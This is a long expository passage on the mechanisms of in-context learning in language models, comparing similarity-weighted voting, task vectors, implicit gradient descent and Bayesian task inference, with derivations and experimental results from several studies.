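The query changes only the size and sign of the result, which always lies along $\bar{y}$. Suppose the task must turn $a$ into $b$ and $b$ into $a$. Both outputs then lie along $\bar{y}$, so $a = cb$ for some number $c$. Since the rule is linear, applying it to both sides gives $b = ca = c^2 b$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. A single blended demonstration can therefore handle a two-way task only if the two items are identical or exact opposites.

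The researchers tested this prediction on Llama-7B with prompts that mixed a task with its reverse, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →".

| Task | Full prompt | Task vector alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Upper case to lower case | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Swap the case | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Swap singular and plural | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Antonyms | 0.83 | 0.73 |

With the vector alone, the model found the right letter but could not determine which case to use. The vector still worked for antonyms, perhaps because the model represents them roughly as opposites. The linear model is a great simplification, but the swapped letters show that one vector at one position does not always capture what the model gets from its prompt. With the full prompt, the model may use several such vectors or return to the demonstrations after reading the query.

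### Task-vector heads and induction heads

The heads behind task vectors are easy to confuse with induction heads because they attend to the demonstrated answers. Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in twelve models on how much it copies and, using Todd and colleagues' measure, on how much it affects the task. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both measures. But the top heads on one measure usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. Removing the best induction heads is therefore likely to damage the task vector too, which could explain why earlier removals did so much harm.

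That is why Yin and Steinhardt kept the top task-vector heads in the removal test described earlier, where removing the induction heads reduced accuracy only a little in larger models. When they did the reverse, removing the task-vector heads but keeping the top induction heads, accuracy still fell sharply. The gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had about the same effect.

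The choice of test affects this result. Many of the tasks came from Todd and colleagues' collection, where the answer is often a word that does not appear in the demonstrations, so the model could not literally copy it. When Yin and Steinhardt instead measured how much predictions improve later in a text, as Olsson and colleagues had, induction heads mattered more than task-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* likewise found that the harm from removing induction heads grew over the course of a text, while the harm from removing task-vector heads largely levelled off.

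The two kinds of head may still be related in how they develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and task-vector heads after about 16,000. Many task-vector heads had started as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying helps models learn the more abstract mechanism, although some task-vector heads never showed much copying.

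Some heads that respond to the task work against the right answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found such heads in three Pythia models, and the brakes in Gao and Gao's circuit have the same effect.

### Recognising a task or learning one

The answer "Yellow" rules out a vote over the labels, but it does not show that the model learned a rule from the examples. The model had already learned that corn is yellow during training, from data that included countless texts naming the colours of things. The demonstrations may only have determined which piece of that knowledge it used.

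Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a task from the demonstrations and applying knowledge from training. Task learning means acquiring a mapping from inputs to labels that training did not provide. In their formal definition, a model that uses only recognition ignores which label belongs to which input:

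$$P_\theta(y \mid x, \{x_i, y_i\}) = P_\theta(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

This definition is stricter than the verbal one. GPT-J knows the capitals of many countries, and yet shuffling the answers in Todd and colleagues' prompts made it miss 61% of the queries it had got right. A model may need the correct pairs to recognise even a familiar task. (Whether such recognition amounts to Bayesian inference is the subject of a later section.)

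Pan and colleagues measured recognition with random labels and learning with arbitrary ones, on 16 classification datasets. Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, scored about ten points above guessing after eight demonstrations. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and a model with 66 billion parameters did as well with arbitrary labels as with normal ones.

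The researchers concede that this might still be "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". A model that recognises sentiment as the topic only has to work out which symbol means "favourable". With arbitrary labels, the model could also still be taking a vote, since the correct symbol appears in the prompt.

*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

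#### Separate heads for the two abilities

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the heads behind each ability. They use "recognition" more narrowly, to mean finding the set of permitted labels. Their recognition heads push the output towards the label words in general, and their learning heads favour the correct label over the others.

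They removed the top 3% of each kind of head from Llama 3 8B and tested it on seven classification datasets with eight demonstrations. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers from the label set fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Accuracy can't exceed that share, so the model did worse than random guessing among the labels, which would be right about 40% of the time. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of answers from the label set by only about 10%.

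The recognition heads attend to the demonstrated labels, while the learning heads attend mostly to the query. This differs from a vote, in which the same heads would both read the labels and choose between them. The learning heads also do more than apply prior knowledge of label words such as "positive" and "negative" to the query, because removing them hurt performance similarly when the labels were "0" and "1".

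Yang and colleagues found that induction heads overlap strongly with recognition heads and that removing them greatly reduced performance, which seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. The tasks may explain the difference. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the answer always came from a short list of labels in the prompt, and a head that copies labels helps keep the model's answers on that list. By their measure, "Yellow" would count as a failure of recognition because it is not one of the demonstrated labels. The most useful kind of head also depends on the task. Adding the output of recognition heads restored most of the accuracy on classification without demonstrations, but adding the output of learning heads helped more with writing film reviews with a requested sentiment.

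### Ciphers that training could not have supplied

A stronger test of learning needs a mapping that the model cannot have memorised. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, created such mappings by replacing some of the words in each input. Under a fixed cipher, "love" might become "today" every time it appears. Under a random cipher, each occurrence of "love" becomes a different word, so there is no code to learn. The same words are open to replacement in both cases, and each substitute is about as common as the original. The researchers took the difference in accuracy between the two ciphers as a measure of task learning. With 20 demonstrations, two of their models scored as follows:

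| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, random | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Qwen2.5 7B, random | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 64.7% | 72.3% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 58.3% | 63.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% |
| HellaSwag (choose an ending) | 29.7% | 31.9% | 52.8% | 62.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolve a pronoun) | 53.7% | 55.5% | 61.3% | 62.5% |

Across four models and four datasets, accuracy was higher with the fixed cipher in 13 of 16 cases. For Llama on Amazon reviews, the gap grew from 4.7 points with five demonstrations to 10.1 with fifty. Recognising the task as sentiment classification would not by itself explain this pattern, so the results are good evidence that models learn something new from the prompt. The amount they learn is modest, however, and the gap was no larger for Llama's 70-billion-parameter version than for the 8-billion one.

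On the reviews, the learning could still be a vote. The labels were the normal ones, and the researchers chose demonstrations that shared replaced words with the query. If "love" always becomes "today", favourable demonstrations will often contain "today". A vote that gives more weight to demonstrations sharing words with the query would then choose "positive" more often for a query containing "today", without deciphering anything.

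The HellaSwag results are harder to explain this way. Each question has its own four endings, and the position of the correct ending in one question does not help predict its position in the next. A vote over the demonstrated answers would therefore be useless, yet Qwen gained 9.5 points. But a fixed cipher keeps repeated words recognisable within a question, which could help a model match an ending to its context without learning the cipher. Llama's gap on HellaSwag did not grow with more demonstrations (2.5 points with five and 0.8 with fifty), so the gains on this dataset may have little to do with learning from examples.

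The same mechanism can support both recognising a task from training and learning a new one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the current symbol sets the probabilities for the next. One attention head built a task vector identifying the chain. A model trained on only a few chains could tell them apart but did badly on new ones. With more varied training, the same kind of head could generalise. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) draws a similar distinction, between retrieving a task learned in training and solving one outside the training range. We therefore cannot tell from the presence of a task vector whether the model has recognised the task or learned it.

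### When the model votes on the task

The task-vector account leaves room for a different kind of vote. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* extracted a separate vector $v_i$ for each demonstration by blocking the final position's attention to all the others. The vector for the whole prompt was close to a weighted sum of these:

$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i.$$

The sums pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vectors, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would be a perfect match). When inserted into prompts without demonstrations, the sums kept most of the real vectors' effect. Each demonstration therefore helps specify the task instead of adding support for a particular answer.

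The heads that build task vectors attend more to demonstrations that fit only one task. In a prompt with "cut → cut", "put → put" and "walk → walked", the first two fit both copying and the past tense, and only the third rules out copying. In prompts with ten demonstrations, three of which fit only one task, those three received 61% of the attention paid to the demonstrations when the demonstrations could attend to one another, and 32% when they could not. For most such tasks, replacing the demonstrations with unrelated ones damaged the vector more than replacing the query did, whereas in a similarity-weighted vote the query would set the weights.

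Whether a vote over labels can also be true depends on the prompt:

| Prompt | Could a vote over labels answer it? | Would recognising a known task be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Colours of foods, with "Yellow" missing | No | Yes |
| Film remarks labelled "positive" and "negative" | Yes | Yes |
| Film remarks labelled "foo" and "bar" | Yes | No, the pairs must show which label is which |
| An unfamiliar rule, with the answer missing | No | No |

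Both accounts can describe the same model in the two film prompts. Some heads may determine what kind of answer the prompt requires, while others copy labels from demonstrations of the same class as the query. With "foo" and "bar", a task vector would have to record which label goes with favourable remarks. A weighted vote uses the same information from the same pairs, so the two could give the same answer to every query.

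A case that fits the last row would rule out both a vote over labels and simple recognition, but such a case is hard to find. An invented rule such as "double the first number and add the second" can give answers that appear in none of the demonstrations. A sceptic could still say that the model has recognised two familiar operations and combined them.

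## Is the model running gradient descent on the examples?

A model could also answer by fitting a rule to the demonstrations as it reads them. Engineers usually fit rules by gradient descent, which means measuring a model's error on some examples, changing each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating. In the gradient-descent account of in-context learning, the activations hold a small, temporary model, and each layer improves its fit.

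This sounds like the opposite of a vote. In the simplest case, however, the first step of gradient descent is a weighted vote.

### Why one step is a vote

Let the temporary model be linear, so that it predicts $w \cdot x$ for an input vector $x$ and a weight vector $w$. The labels are numbers, such as +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". The squared loss measures the error on the demonstrations:

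$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

One step of gradient descent then works as follows:

1. Differentiate the loss. The gradient is $\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$, which is each demonstration's error times its input.
2. Start from $w = 0$. Every prediction is zero, so the gradient is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$.
3. Move against the gradient by a step of size $\eta$, called the learning rate. The new weights are $w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$.
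4. Predict the query's label with the new weights:

$$w_1 \cdot x = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x).$$

The prediction is the sum of the labels, each multiplied by the similarity between its input and the query. A linear attention head, which leaves out the softmax, computes exactly this sum if its query vector is $x$ (scaled by $\eta$), its keys are the $x_i$, and its values are the $y_i$.

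Unlike the weights in the similarity-weighted vote, the weights in this sum need not add up to one, and they can be negative. If a favourable review's vector points away from the query's, its weight is negative and the review counts as a vote for the label "negative".

The starting point matters too. From initial weights $w_0$, the prediction after one step is

$$w_0 \cdot x + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w_0 \cdot x_i)(x_i \cdot x).$$

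The first term is the temporary model's answer before it uses the demonstrations. The formula resembles the earlier one for a vote plus prior knowledge, but here each demonstration's vote is only the difference between its label and the prior's prediction for it.

### Where the two accounts part

Starting from zero again, a second step gives

$$w_2 \cdot x = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i + r_i)(x_i \cdot x), \qquad r_i = y_i - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j\,(x_j \cdot x_i).$$

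The number $r_i$ is the residual, the part of label $i$ that the first step failed to predict. It depends on how similar the demonstrations are to each other, whereas the voting rules defined earlier compare each demonstration only with the query.

Suppose a prompt contains several near-identical reviews and one unusual one. In a weighted vote, each near-copy counts in full. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent soon fits the labels of the near-copies closely, so later steps mostly reduce the error on the unusual review. After enough steps, the weights approach the least-squares solution, which minimizes the total squared error.

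Even then, with a linear model and squared loss, we can write the prediction as a weighted sum of the labels, but each label's weight now depends on all the inputs together. Evidence that the model is running gradient descent rather than voting therefore has to come from the second step or later.

### Transformers trained on number problems

The clearest evidence comes from small transformers that researchers trained on linear regression. Each prompt contains input-output pairs from a new random linear rule, and the network must predict the output for another input.

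Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, first wrote down weights that make one linear attention layer perform one gradient step. Each demonstration is a single token containing both $x_i$ and $y_i$. The layer subtracts the temporary model's prediction from each label, so the next layer receives residuals in place of the original labels. Because the layer changes the labels, the network doesn't have to store $w$. Each additional layer performs another step.

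They then trained a linear attention layer from scratch on prompts with ten demonstrations and ten-dimensional inputs. Its error settled at about 0.2, the same as one gradient step with the best learning rate. After rescaling, the layer's weights matched the hand-built ones, and averaging the two sets left the error unchanged. The trained layer and the gradient step also got worse at the same rate when the inputs were larger than in training.

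This is good evidence about what the layer computes, but it is not evidence against voting, because the layer has also learned a weighted vote. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that one layer performs a type of kernel smoothing, the family that includes the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. They consider this view limited because it does not cover several layers in sequence.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour closely matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every step to speed up learning. For the five-layer network, matching GD++ required a separate learning rate and transformation strength for each layer, ten adjustable numbers in all. Averaging the trained and hand-built weights also no longer worked cleanly. The case for gradient descent is therefore weaker here than for one layer, although the network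 clearly did more than take a single vote. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) also finds a modified form of gradient descent, which rescales the steps by different amounts in different directions.

A single head of ordinary softmax attention could not match one gradient step, but two heads came much closer. When a score $s$ is small, $e^s$ is roughly $1 + s$, so the softmax gives every demonstration a constant weight in addition to the weight from its similarity. The second head can subtract that constant, which also makes negative votes possible.

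#### Better than a single vote

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues used a more standard transformer in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), with softmax attention, 12 layers and 22.4 million parameters. The inputs had 20 dimensions and the prompts had up to 40 demonstrations. They compared the network with least squares, the average label of the three nearest neighbours, and a method that averages $y_i x_i$ and takes the dot product of that average with the query. The last is the one-step vote with $\eta = 1/n$.

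They divided the squared error by 20, so always answering zero would score about 1. For their random inputs, a one-step vote with the best learning rate has an expected error of $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The table uses this formula for the vote.

| Demonstrations | Transformer | Least squares | Best one-step vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0.0006 | 0 | 0.34 |

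With 40 demonstrations, the transformer's error was less than 1/500 of the vote's. The nearest-neighbour method also did far worse than the transformer. In another test, all the demonstration inputs had the same pattern of plus and minus signs, while the query almost always had a different one. A method that depends on close neighbours should do badly here, but the transformer's error was only 0.004 with 40 demonstrations.

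These results rule out a one-step vote for this network, but they do not show that it used gradient descent, since other methods also reach the least-squares answer. The network's method also depended on its training. When Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on rules that used only three of the twenty input numbers, it did better than least squares. Another transformer, trained on decision trees, did better than standard algorithms for learning them.

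Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared individual predictions as well as errors. They trained their main network, which had 16 layers, on eight-dimensional problems with 40 examples each. On data without noise, its predictions were much closer to those of least squares than to those of either a single gradient step or a single pass that updates after each example. Comparing the linear rules implied by the predictions gave the same result.

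The best-matching method changed with the network's depth and the noise in the data. With noisy data it could be ridge regression, which the next section connects to Bayesian inference. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out a gradient step, but also that it can use a different algorithm to update a ridge-regression solution one example at a time. So the fact that a transformer can run gradient descent doesn't prove that it learns to do so in training.

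The researchers could also recover the least-squares weight vector from the activations of late layers. A one-step vote over raw labels does not need these weights, so this suggests that the network fits a rule, though the researchers call the evidence preliminary. As with Garcia's animal counts, finding a quantity in the activations does not prove that the network uses it.

### Softmax attention as a gradient step

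Language models use softmax attention and choose among tokens instead of predicting numbers. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) extended the one-step identity to this case in *Softmax > Linear*.

In classification, the usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct label. Suppose that there are $C$ classes and the temporary model starts with all its weights at zero. It then gives every class a probability of $1/C$. Write the label $\mathbf{y}_i$ as a list with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. One gradient step gives the query these class probabilities:

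$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{y}_i\,(x_i \cdot x)\right).$$

The initial guesses of $1/C$ add the same amount to every class's score, so they cancel in the softmax. The remaining terms are again a vote weighted by similarity.

For softmax attention, the researchers replaced the dot product with a Gaussian kernel, $k(x_i, x) = e^{-\|x_i - x\|^2/2\sigma^2}$. This is equivalent to fitting a linear model to a much richer set of features computed from the input, a procedure called kernel gradient descent. If all inputs have length one, then $\|x_i - x\|^2 = 2 - 2\,x_i \cdot x$, and

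$$k(x_i, x) = e^{-1/\sigma^2}\, e^{x_i \cdot x/\sigma^2}.$$

The first factor is the same for every demonstration. The second is the demonstration's weight in the similarity-weighted vote, with the constant $\beta$ from the first section equal to $1/\sigma^2$. The kernel width $\sigma$ therefore sets how strongly the vote favors demonstrations similar to the query.

Softmax attention also divides by the sum of the ballots. Dragutinović and colleagues describe this as a learning rate that adapts to the context, because the step is smaller when many demonstrations lie near the query. In ordinary gradient descent, however, we fit the model first and can then use it on any query, so a learning rate that depends on the query makes the procedure look more like voting than training.

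They tested these formulas on one-layer networks. Each prompt had 100 points on a five-dimensional sphere, divided equally among five classes, so a plain majority vote would always tie. A point's class was determined by which of five hidden reference points was nearest. The trained linear layer closely matched one ordinary gradient step, and the softmax layer usually matched one step of kernel gradient descent with the adaptive rate.

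The softmax layer classified more accurately than the linear layer, in which many moderately close points could together outweigh a point identical to the query. The softmax layer avoided this by learning a suitable kernel width, and much of its advantage disappeared when the researchers fixed the width at one. Kernel gradient descent with a well-chosen width and a constant learning rate was about as accurate as the full softmax layer, but its predictions were less confident. This is as expected, because the softmax's division changes the probabilities but not which class is most probable.

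Some trained softmax layers used a different strategy, which the researchers call elimination. They attended to the points furthest from the query and treated each one as a vote against its own label.

One layer of softmax attention can thus be both a step of kernel gradient descent and a similarity-weighted vote, and experiments on such a layer cannot settle which description is right. The result about kernel width is the useful one because it shows that training can determine how strongly a vote favours close neighbours.

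### Do pretrained language models do this?

The networks above trained on the same kind of prompts they later had to solve. Language models train on ordinary text, and their ability to learn from demonstrations is a by-product. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some set of transformer weights performs gradient descent on a given task from the claim that pretraining on text produces such weights. The regression studies support only the first claim.

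The transformer also has to turn words into useful vectors before a small temporary model can learn from them. Von Oswald and colleagues addressed part of this problem by putting a feed-forward layer before the attention layer, which allowed their network to fit sine waves. A language model's early layers could likewise supply features for later layers to use. But if those features already separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, a single step of gradient descent, which is a vote over the examples, may be enough. The model also can't work out the colour of corn just by fitting a rule to "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green".

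#### The case for implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the case for pretrained models. They argued that in-context learning is a form of implicit fine-tuning, meaning that it has much the same effect as training the model a little further on the demonstrations. Their derivation first drops the softmax. The output of an attention head is then

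$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\,q,$$

where $W_0 q$ is the result without demonstrations, and the sum runs over the key and value vectors of the demonstration tokens. The sum has the form of a change to $W_0$. A gradient update to a linear layer also has this form, with error signals in place of the $v_i$, so Dai and colleagues call the value vectors "meta-gradients".

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't require value vectors to be error signals. In the regression example, the gradient contains the difference between a prediction and a label. A value vector may contain only the label, in which case the sum is a vote. The same algebra also applies to attention over a recipe or a poem, where there is no task to learn.

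Dai and colleagues compared putting up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same demonstrations. They tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification datasets. To make the two procedures more alike, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, used each demonstration once, and kept the same order. These similarities are therefore part of the design and not findings.

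Fine-tuning and in-context learning differed considerably in accuracy. For the smaller model, average accuracy was 55.4% without demonstrations, 64.2% after fine-tuning and 75.5% with demonstrations in the prompt. Dai and colleagues emphasise that in-context learning also got right 85.56% of the queries that fine-tuning corrected. Any accurate method would score well on this measure. On SST-2, in-context learning got 91.84% of those queries right and 92.7% of all queries right. On some other datasets, it did better on those queries than on all queries.

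They also compared how the two procedures changed the output of each attention layer. The average cosine similarity between the changes was 0.186 in the smaller model and 0.225 in the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes. But both procedures make the model better at the same task, so their effects could share a direction even if their mechanisms differ.

As further support, Dai and colleagues added momentum to attention, by analogy with a common improvement to gradient descent. Average accuracy on six in-context tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. However, this change gives recent tokens extra weight, which they note is already known to help language models, so the gain could have occurred even if the models don't run gradient descent internally.

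#### A comparison with untrained models

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and added a control that the original lacked, an untrained transformer, which cannot learn in context. Across five datasets, the similarity between the two kinds of change averaged about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model. This is a serious problem for the original evidence, because we can infer little about what a model has learned from a score that an untrained network can match.

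They also found a fault in the similarity measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled the activations to a standard length before subtracting the zero-shot activations, which leaves traces of the shared starting point in both differences. As a result, two unrelated random changes can have a similarity of 0.25. Without the scaling, the average similarity over six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The control was less damaging on another measure, which compares changes in attention scores. The trained model did clearly better on two of the five datasets, with 0.31 against 0.05 on one, and about the same or slightly better on the rest. So a modest similarity may be specific to trained models.

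Deutch and colleagues also raise a more basic objection. Fine-tuning computes the error at the end of the network and sends corrections back through all the layers, but when a model reads a prompt, each layer receives information only from earlier layers. The researchers therefore tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and corrects only itself. With this version, the average similarity of the output changes rose from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low, and they caution that larger updates might explain the improvement.

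Their criticism applies to the claim that a language model imitates fine-tuning of its own weights. It does not refute the idea, examined in the regression studies, that the activations contain a small temporary model.

#### Order and accuracy

Shen and colleagues compared outputs instead of activations. They gave LLaMA-7B one to eight demonstrations from four classification datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of a middle or late layer, where a temporary model might plausibly be. In the results they highlight, from news classification with four demonstrations, every fine-tuned version differed clearly from in-context learning in its accuracy and in the tokens to which it assigned the highest probability.

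Fine-tuning on eight demonstrations also worked badly. It needed far more data to reach accuracies comparable to those of in-context learning:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 42% | 69% |
| CB (does one sentence follow from another?) | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 49% | 75% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 36% | 65% |

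This shows that the prompt does something other than ordinary fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against a small temporary model inside the network, because adjusting billions of weights to fit eight examples can easily cause overfitting. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search the whole network for such a model.

Their other main argument is about the order of the examples. Standard gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. In-context learning does depend on order, and in LLaMA it was more sensitive to order than even the versions of gradient descent that can process examples one by one. Deutch and colleagues reply that sequential updates remove the contradiction in principle. The argument also applies beyond gradient descent, since it would equally rule out every voting rule from the first section.

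Shen and colleagues also point out that von Oswald's hand-built key and query matrices would be almost all zeros at LLaMA's size, while LLaMA's real matrices are not. I would not put much weight on this, because a network can represent the same computation in other coordinates, where few entries are zero. Von Oswald and colleagues say their construction is not unique.

### Weight updates that no computer performs

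More recent work has revived the idea of implicit weight changes in a more exact form. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $a_0$ be the attention output for the query without the demonstrations, and $a_1$ the output with them. They define the update

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_1 - a_0)\,a_0^\top}{\|a_0\|^2}.$$

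Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a_0$ gives $W(a_1 - a_0)$, because $a_0^\top a_0 = \|a_0\|^2$. It follows that

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a_0 = W a_1.$$

A network with the updated weights and no demonstrations therefore produces the same output as the original network with demonstrations. This derivation keeps the softmax, unlike Dai and colleagues' derivation. The update has rank one and is the smallest that satisfies the equation.

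The result is exact because it assumes almost nothing about how attention computed $a_1$. If attention had taken a plain majority vote, the same formula would express that vote as a weight update. The formula holds for any prompt, with or without a task, and even for a network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues say that the model never actually performs this update.

The update also depends on the query. A model fitted by gradient descent can use one set of weights for every new input, but here each query generally needs its own $\Delta W$. For linear attention, the update can be separated into a part that depends only on the demonstrations and a part that depends on the query.

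Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time produces a series of updates, which Dherin and colleagues write as gradient descent with a loss that changes at every step. They concede that this form follows from algebra. For any change $G$ to a weight matrix, we can choose a linear loss whose gradient step is exactly $G$. We therefore learn nothing about the model by calling the series gradient descent until someone shows that the loss measures success at the task.

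In one special case, with linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the updates have been shown to add up to one full step of gradient descent on the squared error, which is the one-step vote again. For softmax attention, the evidence comes from experiments with transformers trained on linear functions, in which the implicit updates resembled those of explicit fine-tuning. The resemblance counts as evidence because the updates could have differed, but it was again found in networks trained for the purpose.

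*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the formula to every position in the prompt, to later layers and to more realistic transformer blocks, and confirms it on simple regression tasks. This check shows that the formula covers more of a real transformer, but it cannot show that the transformer is learning by gradient descent.

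A model that took several gradient steps should contain something like the residuals in von Oswald's networks, where each layer passes the remaining errors to the next. In the pretrained models that Gao and Gao studied, the attention heads copied the labels rather than the remaining errors.

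## Is the model inferring the task by Bayes' rule?

In the Bayesian account, the model uses the demonstrations to work out which of the tasks it knows from training the prompt calls for. Its prediction is an average of the answers that the possible tasks would give, with more weight on the more probable tasks:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{t} P(y \mid x, t)\,P(t \mid D).$$

Here $D$ stands for the demonstrations and $t$ runs over the possible tasks. The weight $P(t \mid D)$ is the posterior, the probability of task $t$ after seeing the demonstrations. Bayes' rule obtains it from the prior $P(t)$, the task's probability beforehand:

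$$P(t \mid D) \propto P(t)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, t).$$

The product measures how well the task predicts the demonstrated labels. This formula averages over tasks rather than over demonstrations, as a vote does, so it can easily give "Yellow" for corn. Naming the colour of a food fits "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green" much better than most other tasks do.

### Why training on text might produce Bayesian inference

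*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that documents are consistent. A short biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict its next word, a model has to work out from the opening that the text is a biography. The same ability would help it complete the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was".

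However, no ordinary biography looks like this prompt. After "German" we expect an occupation, and "Mahatma Gandhi" is very unlikely to come next. Each jump between examples therefore adds noise to the inference, but Xie and colleagues proved that it can still succeed.

They assume that each training document has a hidden concept $\theta$, which sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model. Such a model generates text by moving at random between unobserved states, each with its own probabilities for producing tokens. They also assume that the language model has learned the training distribution perfectly, that the prompt's concept $\theta^*$ occurred in training, and that the token separating the examples does not strongly favour a wrong concept. The proof then compares $\theta^*$ with each rival $\theta$:

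1. Take the average log-likelihood ratio per example, $r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$.
2. Apart from the prior, the rival's weight relative to $\theta^*$ is $e^{n r_n(\theta)}$.
3. If the tokens within the examples distinguish the two concepts by more than the noise from the jumps, $r_n(\theta)$ approaches a negative number, and the rival's weight shrinks to zero.
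4. If this happens to every rival, only $\theta^*$ remains, and the model's error rate approaches the lowest possible as the number of examples grows.

Longer examples help because they contain more evidence about the concept without adding more jumps between examples. Xie and colleagues proved, under further conditions, that when some concepts are too similar to tell apart, the excess error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples.

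Much of the Bayesian conclusion follows from assuming that the model fits its training data distribution perfectly. If documents come from a mixture of concepts, the correct probability of the next token is by definition an average over those concepts. The theorem adds a proof that these correct probabilities still favour the right concept when the prompt looks strange. It does not establish how closely a real transformer approximates them, or by what computation.

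To test the idea, the researchers built GINC, an artificial set of 1,000 training documents with about 10 million tokens, generated from only five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and the smallest vocabulary, transformers with 4, 12 and 16 layers scored 60.2%, 81.2% and 84.7%. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and has no attention heads, scored 95.8%. As with the Mamba models tested on flipped labels, learning from demonstrations did not require attention. (Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs do well here because they resemble hidden Markov models.)

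In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept, when the transitions between tokens were random, and when the prompts used concepts absent from training. We would expect the last failure if a model can only choose among concepts it knows. But large language models are less limited. In a post explaining the theory, Stanford AI Lab cites a test in which GPT-3 did almost perfectly on an unnatural task that labelled sports as animals and vegetables as sports. The post suggests that a concept might have several parts, so a model could combine a familiar way of sorting words with a familiar operation such as swapping labels. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because few tasks are new if every combination of known operations counts as known.

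The theory has a better answer to the puzzle of random labels. The topic of the inputs, the list of labels and the layout are also evidence about the task, so random labels remove only one source of evidence. The formula above leaves out the other sources, but we can include some of them by replacing $P(y_i \mid x_i, t)$ with $P(x_i, y_i \mid t)$, the probability of the whole demonstration.

### When Bayes' rule gives a vote

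Suppose that a model ignores the inputs and treats the labels as flips of a coin whose bias $\theta$ is unknown. Before the demonstrations, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally probable. After $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative labels, the posterior is proportional to $\theta^{n_+}(1-\theta)^{n_-}$, and averaging $\theta$ over it gives

$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{n_+ + 1}{n + 2}.$$

This is a majority vote with one imaginary vote added for each label. Three positive labels out of four give the positive label a probability of 4/6, or 0.67, and thirty out of forty give it 31/42, or 0.74. The more frequent label always has the higher probability, so a model that followed this rule would choose the same label as a majority vote.

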